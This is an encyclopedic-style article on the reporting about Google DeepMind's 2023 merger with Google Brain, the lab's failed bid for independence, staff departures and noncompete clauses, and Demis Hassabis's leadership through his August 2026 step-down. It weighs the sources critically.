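# Hugh Langley's reporting on the Google DeepMind merger and Demis Hassabis's leadership

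## The 2023 merger and the reporting on it

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence unit. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging the London lab DeepMind with the California team Google Brain, and made Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, its chief executive, a post he held until August 2026. The unit builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind the chatbot app of the same name.

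Google explained the merger to the public in two upbeat memos. Accounts of events inside the unit have come largely from reporters with sources there, including Hugh Langley of Business Insider. Langley, a former news editor of the technology site TechRadar, covers Google and its parent company Alphabet, according to his TechRadar author page, *Hugh Langley*. Prowly's media database entry, also titled *Hugh Langley*, lists him as a senior tech reporter.

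### Two labs with different jobs

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses people across a wide range of abilities. The lab became known for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither was a Google product. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023), a Bloomberg story from the day of the merger, Alba and Love wrote that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might never be used directly in a product.

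Google Brain started inside Google in 2011. Its researchers built TensorFlow, a software toolkit for neural networks that Google released to the public for free. Brain was part of Google Research, which also produced the transformer, the network design that underlies large language models. By the spring of 2023, Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI's hit chatbot, ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT and Google's own chatbot, Bard, were built on transformers.

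### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told employees about the merger in a note that Google then published on its blog. He wrote that AI was progressing faster than ever and that "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" would speed up Google's own progress. Hassabis was a little more concrete in his memo to staff, which Google DeepMind published the same day. He wanted faster work, closer collaboration, better execution and simpler decision-making. The call for simpler decision-making reads like an admission that two labs with separate chains of command had been slow to make decisions.

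Both men also called the merger a step towards safer AI. Pichai wrote that the unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Neither explained how putting the two groups under one management would make AI safer, and their practical reasons all concerned speed and resources.

Neither memo mentions OpenAI or ChatGPT. Alba and Love mentioned both, and described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Their reading fits the timing better than the official one, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier. By April the merger was already well under way in practice, though not formally. In its February earnings report, Alphabet said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact, and would book the lab under corporate costs because other Alphabet businesses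 were using its technology. Hassabis mentioned that he, Pichai and two Google executives had spent "recent months" coordinating their efforts.

The new structure favoured DeepMind. Hassabis became chief executive of the whole unit, with responsibility for Google's most capable general AI systems, and Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani, from Google, joined the research leadership under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research. Three of the five people who would decide the board's membership (Hassabis, Legg and Kavukcuoglu) came from DeepMind.

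Jeff Dean's position is harder to interpret. Dean had co-founded Google Brain and had been leading Google's AI research. Pichai made him Google's chief scientist, which Pichai called an "elevated role", reporting directly to Pichai and serving both Google Research and the new unit. Dean's first project was to be a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. These became Gemini. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams, which Pichai had not mentioned.

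Pichai's note puts the Brain team under Hassabis and the rest of Google Research under James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society. That leaves no large team for Dean, so the two unnamed people were almost certainly right about the reporting lines. But the reporting lines don't show whether Dean lost a power struggle or was glad to get back to technical work.

### The independence bid

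For years before the merger, DeepMind's leaders had been trying to move the lab away from Google. Business Insider's account begins with the lab's sale to Google in 2014 for $650 million, though other press reports put the price as low as $400 million. Google promised an ethics board as part of the deal, and people at DeepMind feared military use of their technology. TIME has separately reported that the lab's leaders got Google to promise in 2014 never to use DeepMind's AI for military or surveillance purposes. The ethics board did little to reassure outsiders, since Google and DeepMind both refused to name its members.

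DeepMind's leaders then sought a separate legal structure within Alphabet. The plan, codenamed first "Watermelon" and later "Mario", failed. According to Business Insider, Hassabis told staff at a meeting in April 2021 that the bid was over and presented the outcome as a gain, saying DeepMind would have more computing power by staying close to Google.

The Wall Street Journal published the main facts within weeks. Parmy Olson wrote there in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff so "late last month", which matches Business Insider's date. The blog post *Google DeepMind* (2021) quotes the Journal's description of managers who had negotiated "for years" for "an independent legal structure for the sensitive research they do". TIME's shorter version, in which the lab's leaders made a bid for autonomy "in 2021", gives the year the bid failed but omits the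 earlier years of negotiation.

DeepMind's founders suggested, among other things, giving the lab the same legal structure as a nonprofit, according to techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of The Verge's summary of Olson's story. They argued that no single corporation should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Google replied that such a structure made no sense given how much money it had put into the lab.

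The two sides were largely arguing about different things. The founders' case depends on AGI being both achievable and unlike any other corporate asset. If it is, the usual rule that whoever pays for research owns the results starts to look reckless. Google's case doesn't depend on any view about AGI. It had bought the company and was covering large losses, and DeepMind was asking it to keep paying while having less say over the results. Even if the founders' worry was entirely reasonable, it is easy to see why no parent company would agree to this. The founders probably had their best chance to insist on a structure before the sale, when Facebook and Elon Musk were also courting the lab. By 2021 they had only a promise about weapons and a board whose members were not publicly known.

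Hassabis's argument about computing power deserves some credit, because training large models takes enormous amounts of hardware, and Google had it. Two years later he gave the same reason for the merger, writing of joining the labs' talent with Google's "computing power, infrastructure and resources". But when he made the argument to his staff, he had just lost the negotiation and had no other good news to offer them. Business Insider's account shows how he presented the outcome, but not whether he believed what he said.

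### Mallaby's biography

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had access to Hassabis that Business Insider lacked. His 480-page biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026 and draws on more than thirty hours of interviews with him, according to a summary at tianpan.co (2026). Some of its scenes, such as the poker game at which Hassabis recruited Suleyman, almost certainly came from Hassabis himself.

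Both accounts put the price at $650 million and present Google's resources as what DeepMind gained from the relationship. They differ on when Hassabis came to see it that way. In Business Insider's story, the computing power appears at the end, as the upside of a defeat. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Mallaby says Hassabis already knew when he sold the lab that the AI race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it.

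Both versions could be true. DeepMind wanted its separate structure inside Alphabet, so a founder who sold for the money in 2014 could have spent the following years trying to keep the money and loosen Alphabet's control. But Mallaby's version seems influenced by hindsight. He spoke to Axios about the sale in March 2026, after Gemini had pushed OpenAI into what Axios called a "code red" frenzy, and he said the big surprise was the strength of the counterpunch from "Google plus Demis". People can easily remember a decision that turned out well as foresight, and Hassabis is the main source for what he was thinking in 2014.

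That doesn't make the book flattering. According to tianpan.co's summary, Mallaby also says Hassabis grasped the importance of the transformer later than he should have. The interviews are strongest on what Hassabis thought and remembers, but a reader who wants to know how his decisions affected the people who worked under him needs their accounts too.

### Business Insider's articles and their sources

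Business Insider's longest treatment of the subject is a July 2025 profile of Hassabis, for which it spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees and others close to the company, most of them unnamed. Google declined to make Hassabis available. An earlier article, on the noncompete agreements that keep some departing staff from joining rivals for up to a year, relies on four former employees. It had appeared by 8 April 2025, when *Why Google is paying AI talent to do nothing* (Gülen, 2025) reported its findings. Copies of both articles circulate without a byline, so they can be safely attributed only to Business Insider, not to Langley personally. Prowly does list two other Business Insider pieces under his name, "5 reasons Google has never looked stronger" and "How Google Is Disrupting Itself to Beat OpenAI", both about Google's recovery after ChatGPT.

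The reporter usually knows who an unnamed source is and can judge whether that person witnessed the events they describe. A careful outlet will also look for a second witness. Readers have to trust that this checking was done, and they can't see what the source stands to gain. How much this matters depends on the kind of claim.

The noncompetes are about the best case for anonymous sourcing. Someone who has left the lab knows how long the contract kept them from working elsewhere, and four people are unlikely to be wrong in the same way about something they signed, even if they may resent it. But four people can't show how many of their colleagues had the same terms. Google DeepMind employed about 6,000 people in 2025, so Gülen was correct to write of "some" AI staff.

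The same limit applies to the profile's dozen or so sources, and their subject is harder. A dozen people is about one for every 500 employees, and they are not a random sample, because people who talk to reporters tend to have something they want known. If several of them describe the same meeting, it very probably happened much as they say, but if several describe low morale, that shows only that some people had low morale, not what share of the workforce did. The complaints also couldn't be put to Hassabis in an interview, because he was unavailable.

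Claims from one person need even more caution. Semafor's article on Hassabis's departure, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, quotes a single executive who said "the feeling at Google" was that the change of management would speed up AI development. An executive can report their own view and perhaps that of the colleagues they talk to, but can't know the mood of an entire company. Executives also have an obvious interest in describing a leadership change as good news. The quotation is decent evidence of how at least one senior person at Google wanted the change understood.

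Gülen's article retells Business Insider's, so it adds no new evidence for the noncompete story, which rests on four former employees' accounts. The end of the independence bid is better supported, because the Journal had reported it from its own sources within weeks of the meeting.

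## How two rival labs were combined

Google told Business Insider that the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain had been "very smooth". But insiders who spoke to the outlet for its July 2025 profile of Hassabis described two groups that had competed for years and then fought over who would be in charge.

### Rivalry and the locked code

The two labs had each tried to publish results before the other could. Hassabis also had DeepMind's code locked so that Google employees couldn't access it, even though Google owned DeepMind. DeepMind was seeking independence, so it had good reason to keep its code separate.

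The lock became a problem once the two groups had to build one model. Someone can restore access to a codebase in an afternoon, but engineers who have never seen it may need months to learn how it works. People who once hid their results from each other also have to get used to sharing unfinished work.

The profile's sources may not all have known about the lock, but an engineer at Google could have checked the claim by trying to open the code.

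Big Technology's *Can Demis Hassabis Save Google?*, a 2024 profile based on interviews with Hassabis and people who had worked with him, also supports the account of a rivalry. It doesn't mention locked code, but it describes a lab that "worked to wall itself off" from Google. Several former DeepMind employees said their side had a sense of superiority, and the two labs struggled to communicate. One former engineer got in trouble for writing a paper with someone from Brain, because managers couldn't see why anyone would look for collaborators outside DeepMind. The same people may have talked to both outlets, so the accounts may not be independent. Still, the engineer's story is first-hand and specific, and it fits well with the report of locked code.

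Big Technology suggests that DeepMind may have put up the wall because it feared Google's interest in products would distract it from AGI, or that the cause may have been plain tribalism. Ynetnews' *AI wars*, a summary of a report by the technology publication The Information, attributes the hostility mostly to disagreements about ethical oversight. That sounds more like DeepMind's quarrel with Google's management over independence than a feud between researchers. Business Insider's *Google and DeepMind must put aside years of rivalry* (2023) even lists AI ethics among the subjects on which DeepMind and Google had worked closely.

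A shortage of computing power brought the labs together. Each wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, according to The Decoder's *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition*, another summary of the same report. Two such projects would have needed enormous amounts of hardware, and a person familiar with the situation said the labs had "little choice but to work together". They had started on Gemini some weeks before Google announced the merger. Hassabis later gave much the same reason in an interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, saying that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two efforts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

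The researchers had not made up when they came together. In the headline of a report by Jon Victor and Amir Efrati, The Information said that Google and DeepMind had agreed to "pause grudges", and a pause was about as much as anyone could have expected by then.

### Who would report to whom

According to Business Insider's profile, deciding who would report to whom caused infighting. Two labs that do similar work have two sets of managers, and if both labs have been planning a large language model, each has someone who expects to lead it. After a merger, one of those people usually ends up working for the other or looking for another role. The April announcement settled the top positions, mostly in DeepMind's favour, but left many lower positions open to dispute.

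Eight days after the announcement, Business Insider relayed a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter said the restructuring would probably "ruffle lots of feathers" and lead to resignations, even if it made Google more tightly run. This forecast can't confirm that the infighting happened, but it shows that people who knew the labs expected trouble before any job losses could have given them a grievance.

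Hassabis may not have been the ideal person to settle disputes between the two labs. "I can do management, but it's not my passion," he told Big Technology a year into the job, adding that he always tried to put research first.

The claim of "infighting" is harder to check than the claim that a codebase was locked. Someone who lost a team will remember a fight, while the person who gained it will remember a reorganisation. Google's description, "very smooth", is no more precise. There was almost certainly some fighting, but establishing how much, and whether it delayed Gemini, would take names and dates.

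The division of responsibilities set in 2023 also changed. Kavukcuoglu, the DeepMind research chief, moved to Google's California headquarters in 2025, and some leaders in London then had less say over Gemini's technical direction, according to a single source in Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (2026).

### Incompatible software

DeepMind also used different programming technology from Brain, and insiders told Business Insider that DeepMind had chosen it to avoid depending on Google teams. Researchers write neural networks in a software framework, which turns the model into instructions for the chips and handles the training. Pichai's announcement of the merger, titled *Google DeepMind*, credited the two groups with the well-known frameworks TensorFlow and JAX.

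A team that relies on another team's software has to wait for its fixes and live with its priorities. DeepMind was trying to loosen its ties to Google, so it was sensible to avoid this. But separate tools caused problems later, because code written for one set generally won't run on another. Engineers have to rewrite it and check that the new version behaves like the old one. A small numerical difference can spoil a long training run, and The Decoder put the hardware for Gemini at tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips. The engineers also have to agree on whose tools to keep, which reopens the question of who is in charge.

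Google replied that the technical issues had been resolved. In doing so it acknowledged that they had existed, which makes this the best supported of the complaints, regardless of how many insiders raised it. Google's reply is also believable, because it announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, ten months after the merger, and would have struggled to do that if the unit's two halves still couldn't use each other's code.

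### The people who left and the people who were glad

Dozens of DeepMind employees left because of internal politics and a very good job market, according to Business Insider's profile. The two causes are hard to separate, even for the person leaving, because a researcher who is tired of office politics will put up with it for longer if nobody else is offering twice the salary.

Dozens of departures are a small share of a unit with thousands of employees, although the loss depends a lot on who left. The best numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track research and advanced engineering staff at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that Zeki found that in the second quarter of 2023, when the merger took place, about twelve such people joined Google DeepMind for every one who left. By the third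 quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one.

Zeki's data make a mass exodus of researchers in the spring of 2023 very unlikely, but they don't rule out that the merger drove some people out. They leave out managers and executives, who had the most to lose in a fight over reporting lines. The ratio for that quarter could also be too high if Zeki counted Brain employees as new arrivals when they changed the employer on their public profiles. And some people who resigned in 2023 would not have joined a competitor until 2024, because of the noncompetes described below.

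The later decline seems to have more to do with competitors' money and the unit's direction than with old feuds. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former employees told Nolan about aggressive poaching, the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and falling morale. A former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

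That complaint is about the purpose of the merged unit. Better relations with Brain would have done nothing to fix it.

Other employees told Business Insider that they welcomed the new urgency and the return of Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder, who had given up his executive role in 2019. Hassabis has described Brin as deep in the details and programming, according to Lichtenberg. Seeing a founder write code may well have encouraged engineers who had watched OpenAI overtake Google.

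Reactions were just as mixed outside the unit. The Information found that the rush to improve the chatbot Bard had "startled some staff and invigorated others", as a feature that once took a quarter to prepare now took a week. On the day of the merger, Alba and Love wrote that Google's hurry to release generative AI had left some workers demoralised. The same split appeared in teams that were not involved in DeepMind's feud with Brain, so much of the unhappiness probably came from the race with OpenAI.

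### The noncompetes

Those who did want to leave DeepMind for a competitor sometimes had to wait. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing four former employees, that some staff in Britain had signed contracts with noncompete clauses. According to heise online's summary, *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, employees who resign stop working but may not join a rival such as OpenAI or Meta for a set period. Google keeps paying their salary during that time, an arrangement often called garden leave. The length depends on factors such as how long they have worked there and how important they are. Two of the four said six months was common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini, and some senior researchers had a full year.

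A year's pay for no work has drawbacks for a researcher, even if it may sound generous. AI changes so fast that a researcher who sits out a year comes back with outdated knowledge, and a start-up that needs someone now may not hold a job open that long.

Staff in California, where Brain was based, don't face this because state law voids almost all noncompetes. English courts will enforce one if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. An employee in California could therefore resign and start at OpenAI within days, while a colleague in Britain working on the same model had to wait months. Some employees in Britain were so frustrated that they thought about looking for work in the United States. The rules there vary by state, and a federal ban adopted in 2024 never took effect, so heise online was too broad in writing that such clauses are no longer allowed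 in the country.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had become a vice president at Microsoft AI, made the complaint public in late March 2025. He wrote on X that DeepMind employees contacted him every week, in despair, to ask how they could escape their notice periods and noncompetes. He advised people "don't sign these contracts", but Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* pointed out that this is hard for anyone who needs a steady income. De Freitas had an interest here, since Microsoft was competing for the same people. But frustrated employees would naturally write to an executive at a rival lab, so there is little reason to doubt that the messages existed.

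Google called its terms standard market practice. That is a fair defence in Europe, where German law, for example, allows noncompetes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. It is a weaker defence to an employee who compares the contract with a California colleague's.

These contracts are evidence of a contest for staff, not of a culture clash. A noncompete only hinders a move to a competitor, and Google would have no reason to pay for that unless competitors wanted its people. An unhappy researcher could still leave for a university or an unrelated business. None of the four former employees' complaints, as heise online summarises them, concerns Brain. But the clauses make discontent harder to measure, because some people who would otherwise have left presumably stayed.

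### Hassabis's version

In early April 2026, Hassabis gave his own account of the period on 20VC, a podcast hosted by the investor Harry Stebbings. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, he credited the unit's progress to talent from around the company "pushing in one direction", access to far more computing power, and relentless focus and pace. He said the unit had to return almost to its "startup or entrepreneurial roots" and ship things quickly. He called the competition "ferocious" and said that people with twenty or thirty years in the industry were telling him they had never seen a more intense environment.

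Hassabis's point about computing power is the best supported, since former employees and outside reporters gave the same reason years earlier. His claim of a return to start-up roots is more doubtful. DeepMind was small and ambitious before Google bought it, but it was known for research and never made a habit of shipping products quickly. The former engineer quoted by Nolan experienced what Hassabis calls a return as a sudden change of job.

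Many people expected the merger to fail because the two labs were eight time zones apart and in the middle of a race, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. Mallaby thinks it succeeded largely because Hassabis brought in the "strike team", a method he knew from making video games. Researchers follow their own ideas until the leadership picks a moment to stop, and then everyone moves onto one shared codebase to reach a defined goal. DeepMind had worked this way on AlphaGo and AlphaFold, but Brain had no equivalent. Within two and a half years, Gemini was ahead of OpenAI's models on benchmarks.

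Mallaby's explanation fits the insiders' complaints well. The locked code and mismatched software had ruled out a single shared codebase, so building one would have meant solving both problems. It is hard to tell how much the method contributed to Gemini's success, because the merger also brought more hardware and put both labs' researchers on one model. Gemini's success also doesn't show that the merger was smooth, since a painful reorganisation can still produce a good model.

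The strike team method also takes researchers away from their own ideas, which was easier to accept in DeepMind's earlier projects. AlphaGo's researchers could go back to their own ideas after the match, but Gemini always has a next version. In more than one conversation with Mallaby, Hassabis has said that work on Gemini no longer draws effort away from the pursuit of AGI, because each new model now counts as a scientific advance in itself. Researchers who agree with him have lost very little, but those who disagree may have to wait a long time to return to their own work.

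## Hassabis's power over Google's AI products

Hassabis had begun to turn DeepMind towards a product before Google merged the labs. According to Business Insider's July 2025 profile, he planned in 2022 to have the lab build an AI assistant, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. The plan is plausible because DeepMind published a chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. It only slightly complicates the story that DeepMind was a pure research lab until Google pushed it to make products, since a lab that wants to reach AGI has good reasons to build an assistant even if no customer ever uses it.

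Brain had been working on an assistant too, and the merged unit combined the two efforts. For the next year and a half, though, Hassabis's teams mostly built models, while other parts of Google ran the products that used them.

### The Gemini app

Until October 2024 the Gemini app belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division that also ran Search and advertising. On 17 October Pichai moved the app team to Google DeepMind. In a note to employees, *The AI opportunity* (2024), he said he expected better "feedback loops", faster deployment of new models in the app, and more efficient post-training, the stage in which engineers adjust how a trained model behaves.

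These reasons make sense. Users run into a chatbot's failures, and the post-training team needs to know about them to correct the model. If the app and the model belong to different divisions, a request from one team to the other may have to go up one chain of command and down another.

Hassabis controlled the models and the chatbot, but not all of Google's AI products. In the same note, Pichai moved the Google Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home to the hardware division, and put Nick Fox in charge of Search, advertising, maps and shopping. Search used Gemini for AI Overviews, the summaries above its results, and together with advertising it earned most of Google's money. Four days after the note, Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) overstated his control by putting him in the "driver's seat" for all of Google's AI efforts.

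### AI Studio and Vertex

AI Studio is a website where developers try out Gemini models before building them into their own software. Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing services, offered the same models through Vertex AI, which was aimed mainly at companies that wanted them alongside other cloud services. A large bank would probably choose Vertex AI and a student would choose AI Studio, but a growing start-up could reasonably use either, so two Google teams could compete for the same customer with the same model.

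According to Business Insider's profile, the overlap led to a dispute that Hassabis helped settle. AI Studio moved from Google Cloud to Google DeepMind in January 2025, while Vertex stayed in Google Cloud. Logan Kilpatrick, AI Studio's product lead, gave Google's public explanation in a post on X, which Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind* reproduced. He wrote that the move would "accelerate the research to developer pipeline" and that the Gemini API, through which outside software sends requests to the models, was also moving.

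A post like that wouldn't be expected to mention a quarrel, so the omission is only weak evidence against one. The move is certain, but the evidence for the quarrel comes from insiders' accounts. Hassabis's role is the hardest part to check, since only a few people would have been present. Three months earlier, Pichai had given general reasons for bringing product teams closer to the models, and they apply equally well to AI Studio. He might have moved it even if Hassabis had never intervened.

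After the move, a start-up could still choose between two overlapping Google products with the same models, but the products now belonged to different divisions. Hassabis had gained the developers, while Google Cloud kept its corporate customers.

### "More power but less control"

The profile's central claim is that the merger gave Hassabis "more power but less control". Power here means authority over people and products. Hassabis could decide what thousands of researchers worked on and, after October 2024, what went into the Gemini app. Control means a say in how Google uses the technology: who may buy it, for what purposes, and how soon it has to ship. Each new team added to his power but also tied his researchers more closely to Google's customers and deadlines, most contentiously through its defence contracts.

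Running Google's main AI unit evidently didn't guarantee Hassabis first claim on Google's AI chips. Google's computing power had been his main argument for staying close to the company, but by August 2026 many of the unit's researchers were frustrated by how little access they had to the chips, according to a CNBC report that The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* summarised. Google Cloud was selling the same chips to Anthropic, one of the companies those researchers were supposed to beat.

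The phrase "less control" implies that Hassabis had control to lose. Legally he had very little, as the failed independence bid had shown. He did have distance from Google's business, because its main products depended little on DeepMind's models. The merger probably reduced his formal authority less than the phrase suggests, but it put his work at the centre of that business, where other executives had strong views about what to do with it.

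In 2024, a year before the profile, sources told The Information that Hassabis was "deeply frustrated" by the merger and by Google's focus on commercial AI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. They also said he had considered leaving Google before the merger, and had since made organisational changes to give pure research more weight again.

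Hassabis said something similar on the record that year. "I'd rather it would have stayed more of a scientific level," he told Axios, adding that AI had become too popular for that. He was talking about the whole field and didn't blame Google, so the quote supports only the milder part of The Information's story. His colleagues may have misread his mood, or he may have complained about the job without wanting to give it up.

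Hassabis took charge of a mass-market chatbot even though he was frustrated by commerce that same year. Constantin (2026) writes in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis demanded and won more control after an image-generation "fiasco" at Google in 2024, which may help explain the decision. He may have concluded that if his models were going into products anyway, he would rather run the products himself.

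### The question of succeeding Pichai

Business Insider's profile also raised the possibility that Hassabis would one day succeed Pichai. One employee compared his rise with Pichai's. Pichai ran the Chrome browser, then took on Android and later most of Google's other products, before becoming chief executive in 2015. Hassabis had gathered teams in a somewhat similar way. Others doubted that he would want the job.

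The comparison had a weakness even in 2025, because Pichai was managing the products Google depended on by the time of his promotion, whereas Hassabis had never run Search, advertising or Google Cloud. Alphabet's board chooses the chief executive, and a career pattern noticed by an employee is not evidence of what the board was thinking.

The doubters were probably right. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Semafor in August 2026 that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a tech executive rather than a scientist. Running Alphabet would have meant much more executive work. Some people now predict that Kavukcuoglu will succeed Pichai instead, according to Constantin, who doesn't name them.

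### The change of August 2026

Hassabis's authority over products was already shrinking when Business Insider published its July 2025 profile, which described his growing power and the teams he had gathered. A month earlier, Pichai had named Hassabis's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. Kavukcuoglu was to coordinate future AI products across the company and report directly to Pichai on that work.

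On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president under Pichai, without the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted that day in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Jeff Dean left Google at the same time to start a company, Discovery Loop, with three colleagues. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5%, depending on the report.

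Google published the memos to staff as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In his memo, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu responsibility for Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams. These are largely the teams Hassabis had gathered since 2023. Business Insider had been right that models and products were coming together under one manager, and that arrangement continued after the manager changed.

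#### His own choice

Hassabis told staff he had decided to hand over his daily duties to concentrate on "the big picture" as AGI drew near. He wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while". Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role.

Semafor's two sources agreed that nobody had pushed Hassabis out and that he had been passing his duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. Martin Peers of The Information thought the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit day to day.

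Business Insider read the change in much the same way. According to TechRepublic's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*, the outlet said the change gave Hassabis more room for research while Kavukcuoglu ran the organisation and moved its work towards commercial products. TechRepublic credits this to Business Insider without naming Langley.

#### A shift of power to California

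Other reports put more emphasis on location, since Kavukcuoglu was by then based at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. According to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, a dozen people familiar with the company, including current and former staff, described a fundamental reordering that concentrated power in California and strengthened Sergey Brin's influence.

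Three DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* thought that losing a chief executive without a replacement meant Google was partly absorbing the lab. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

Google disputed this. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the unit's leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in its research.

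In another, darker account, Hassabis fell out with others at Google. This account comes from Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, who had broken the news of the failed independence bid five years earlier. Constantin relays it as informed speculation, which seems right.

Both main readings could be true. Hassabis may have been glad to give up work he disliked, while Pichai took the opportunity to bring the unit closer to headquarters. Semafor's sources know something about what Hassabis wanted, though people close to a departing executive tend to prefer a story in which he chose to go. The engineers can see who reports to whom and where the managers are based, but not why Hassabis agreed.

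The missing title is the best evidence that more than personal preference was involved. A wish to do science explains why Hassabis would leave the post, but not why Pichai left it empty. Perhaps the title was only a courtesy to a founder, but Hassabis had held it through twelve years of Google's ownership, and staff in London had some reason to see its disappearance as a loss of independence.

#### Delays and departures

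The change came during a difficult period for the unit. Google had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had not released it by August. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize AI that writes code. One told Nolan that the mistakes had started in the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Google accepted that it needed to improve at coding and at agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and said its teams were working on it. Some company sources also linked the delay to low morale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.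 But the delay could easily have caused the low morale instead, since Nolan's sources said that having to catch up again had hurt morale.

Google did not give the delays as a reason for Hassabis's move, and it said his move and Dean's were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The denial alone is weak evidence, because a company would be unlikely to announce that it had demoted a Nobel laureate for missing deadlines. The dates support Google's account more strongly. If the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, Hassabis was already handing Gemini to Kavukcuoglu at the time. Pichai then promoted Kavukcuoglu, which he probably would not have done if he were punishing the person responsible.

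Employees complained about Hassabis. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini part of the office, while Brin was "incredibly hands-on". Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Both statements may be true if Hassabis still came to work but no longer ran Gemini. According to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Brin and Kavukcuoglu were the ones directly involved in a special team that Google had assembled by April 2026 to improve coding.

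### Gemini since the change

A month into Kavukcuoglu's tenure, Google had released four of its smaller, faster Flash models in 106 days but no new flagship, Fortune reported. Artificial Analysis (2026), which independently tests AI models, had ranked a Google model first in February. By August its chief executive, Micah Hill-Smith, ranked Google's best released model behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Google regained first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, although only selected users had access to it.

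Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis found it slightly more capable than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. It still ranked Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, two places below Google's position three weeks earlier.

The new structure can't explain all of the recovery, which came too soon after August. Google was already training Gemini 4 before the announcement, and Hassabis mentioned it by name in his memo. But if Kavukcuoglu had been running Gemini for a year by then, as Semafor's sources and Peers believed, he deserves much of the credit for Gemini 4 and a good share of the blame for the late Gemini 3.5 Pro.

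## Products, research and safety inside the unit

As Google moved more of its AI products into Hassabis's unit, the researchers' work changed. According to Business Insider's July 2025 profile, people who had joined an academic-style lab found that Google now wanted them to build products and kept findings about Gemini or AGI internal.

### Research and products

The best evidence for a change in priorities comes from the AlphaFold team. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The newspaper had analysed recent job moves as well as talking to insiders, so the finding doesn't rest only on insiders' opinions. Some of the scientists may have welcomed a new problem after largely solving the old one. But Nolan reported that the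 AlphaFold veterans Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel had left for Anthropic, as Jumper had.

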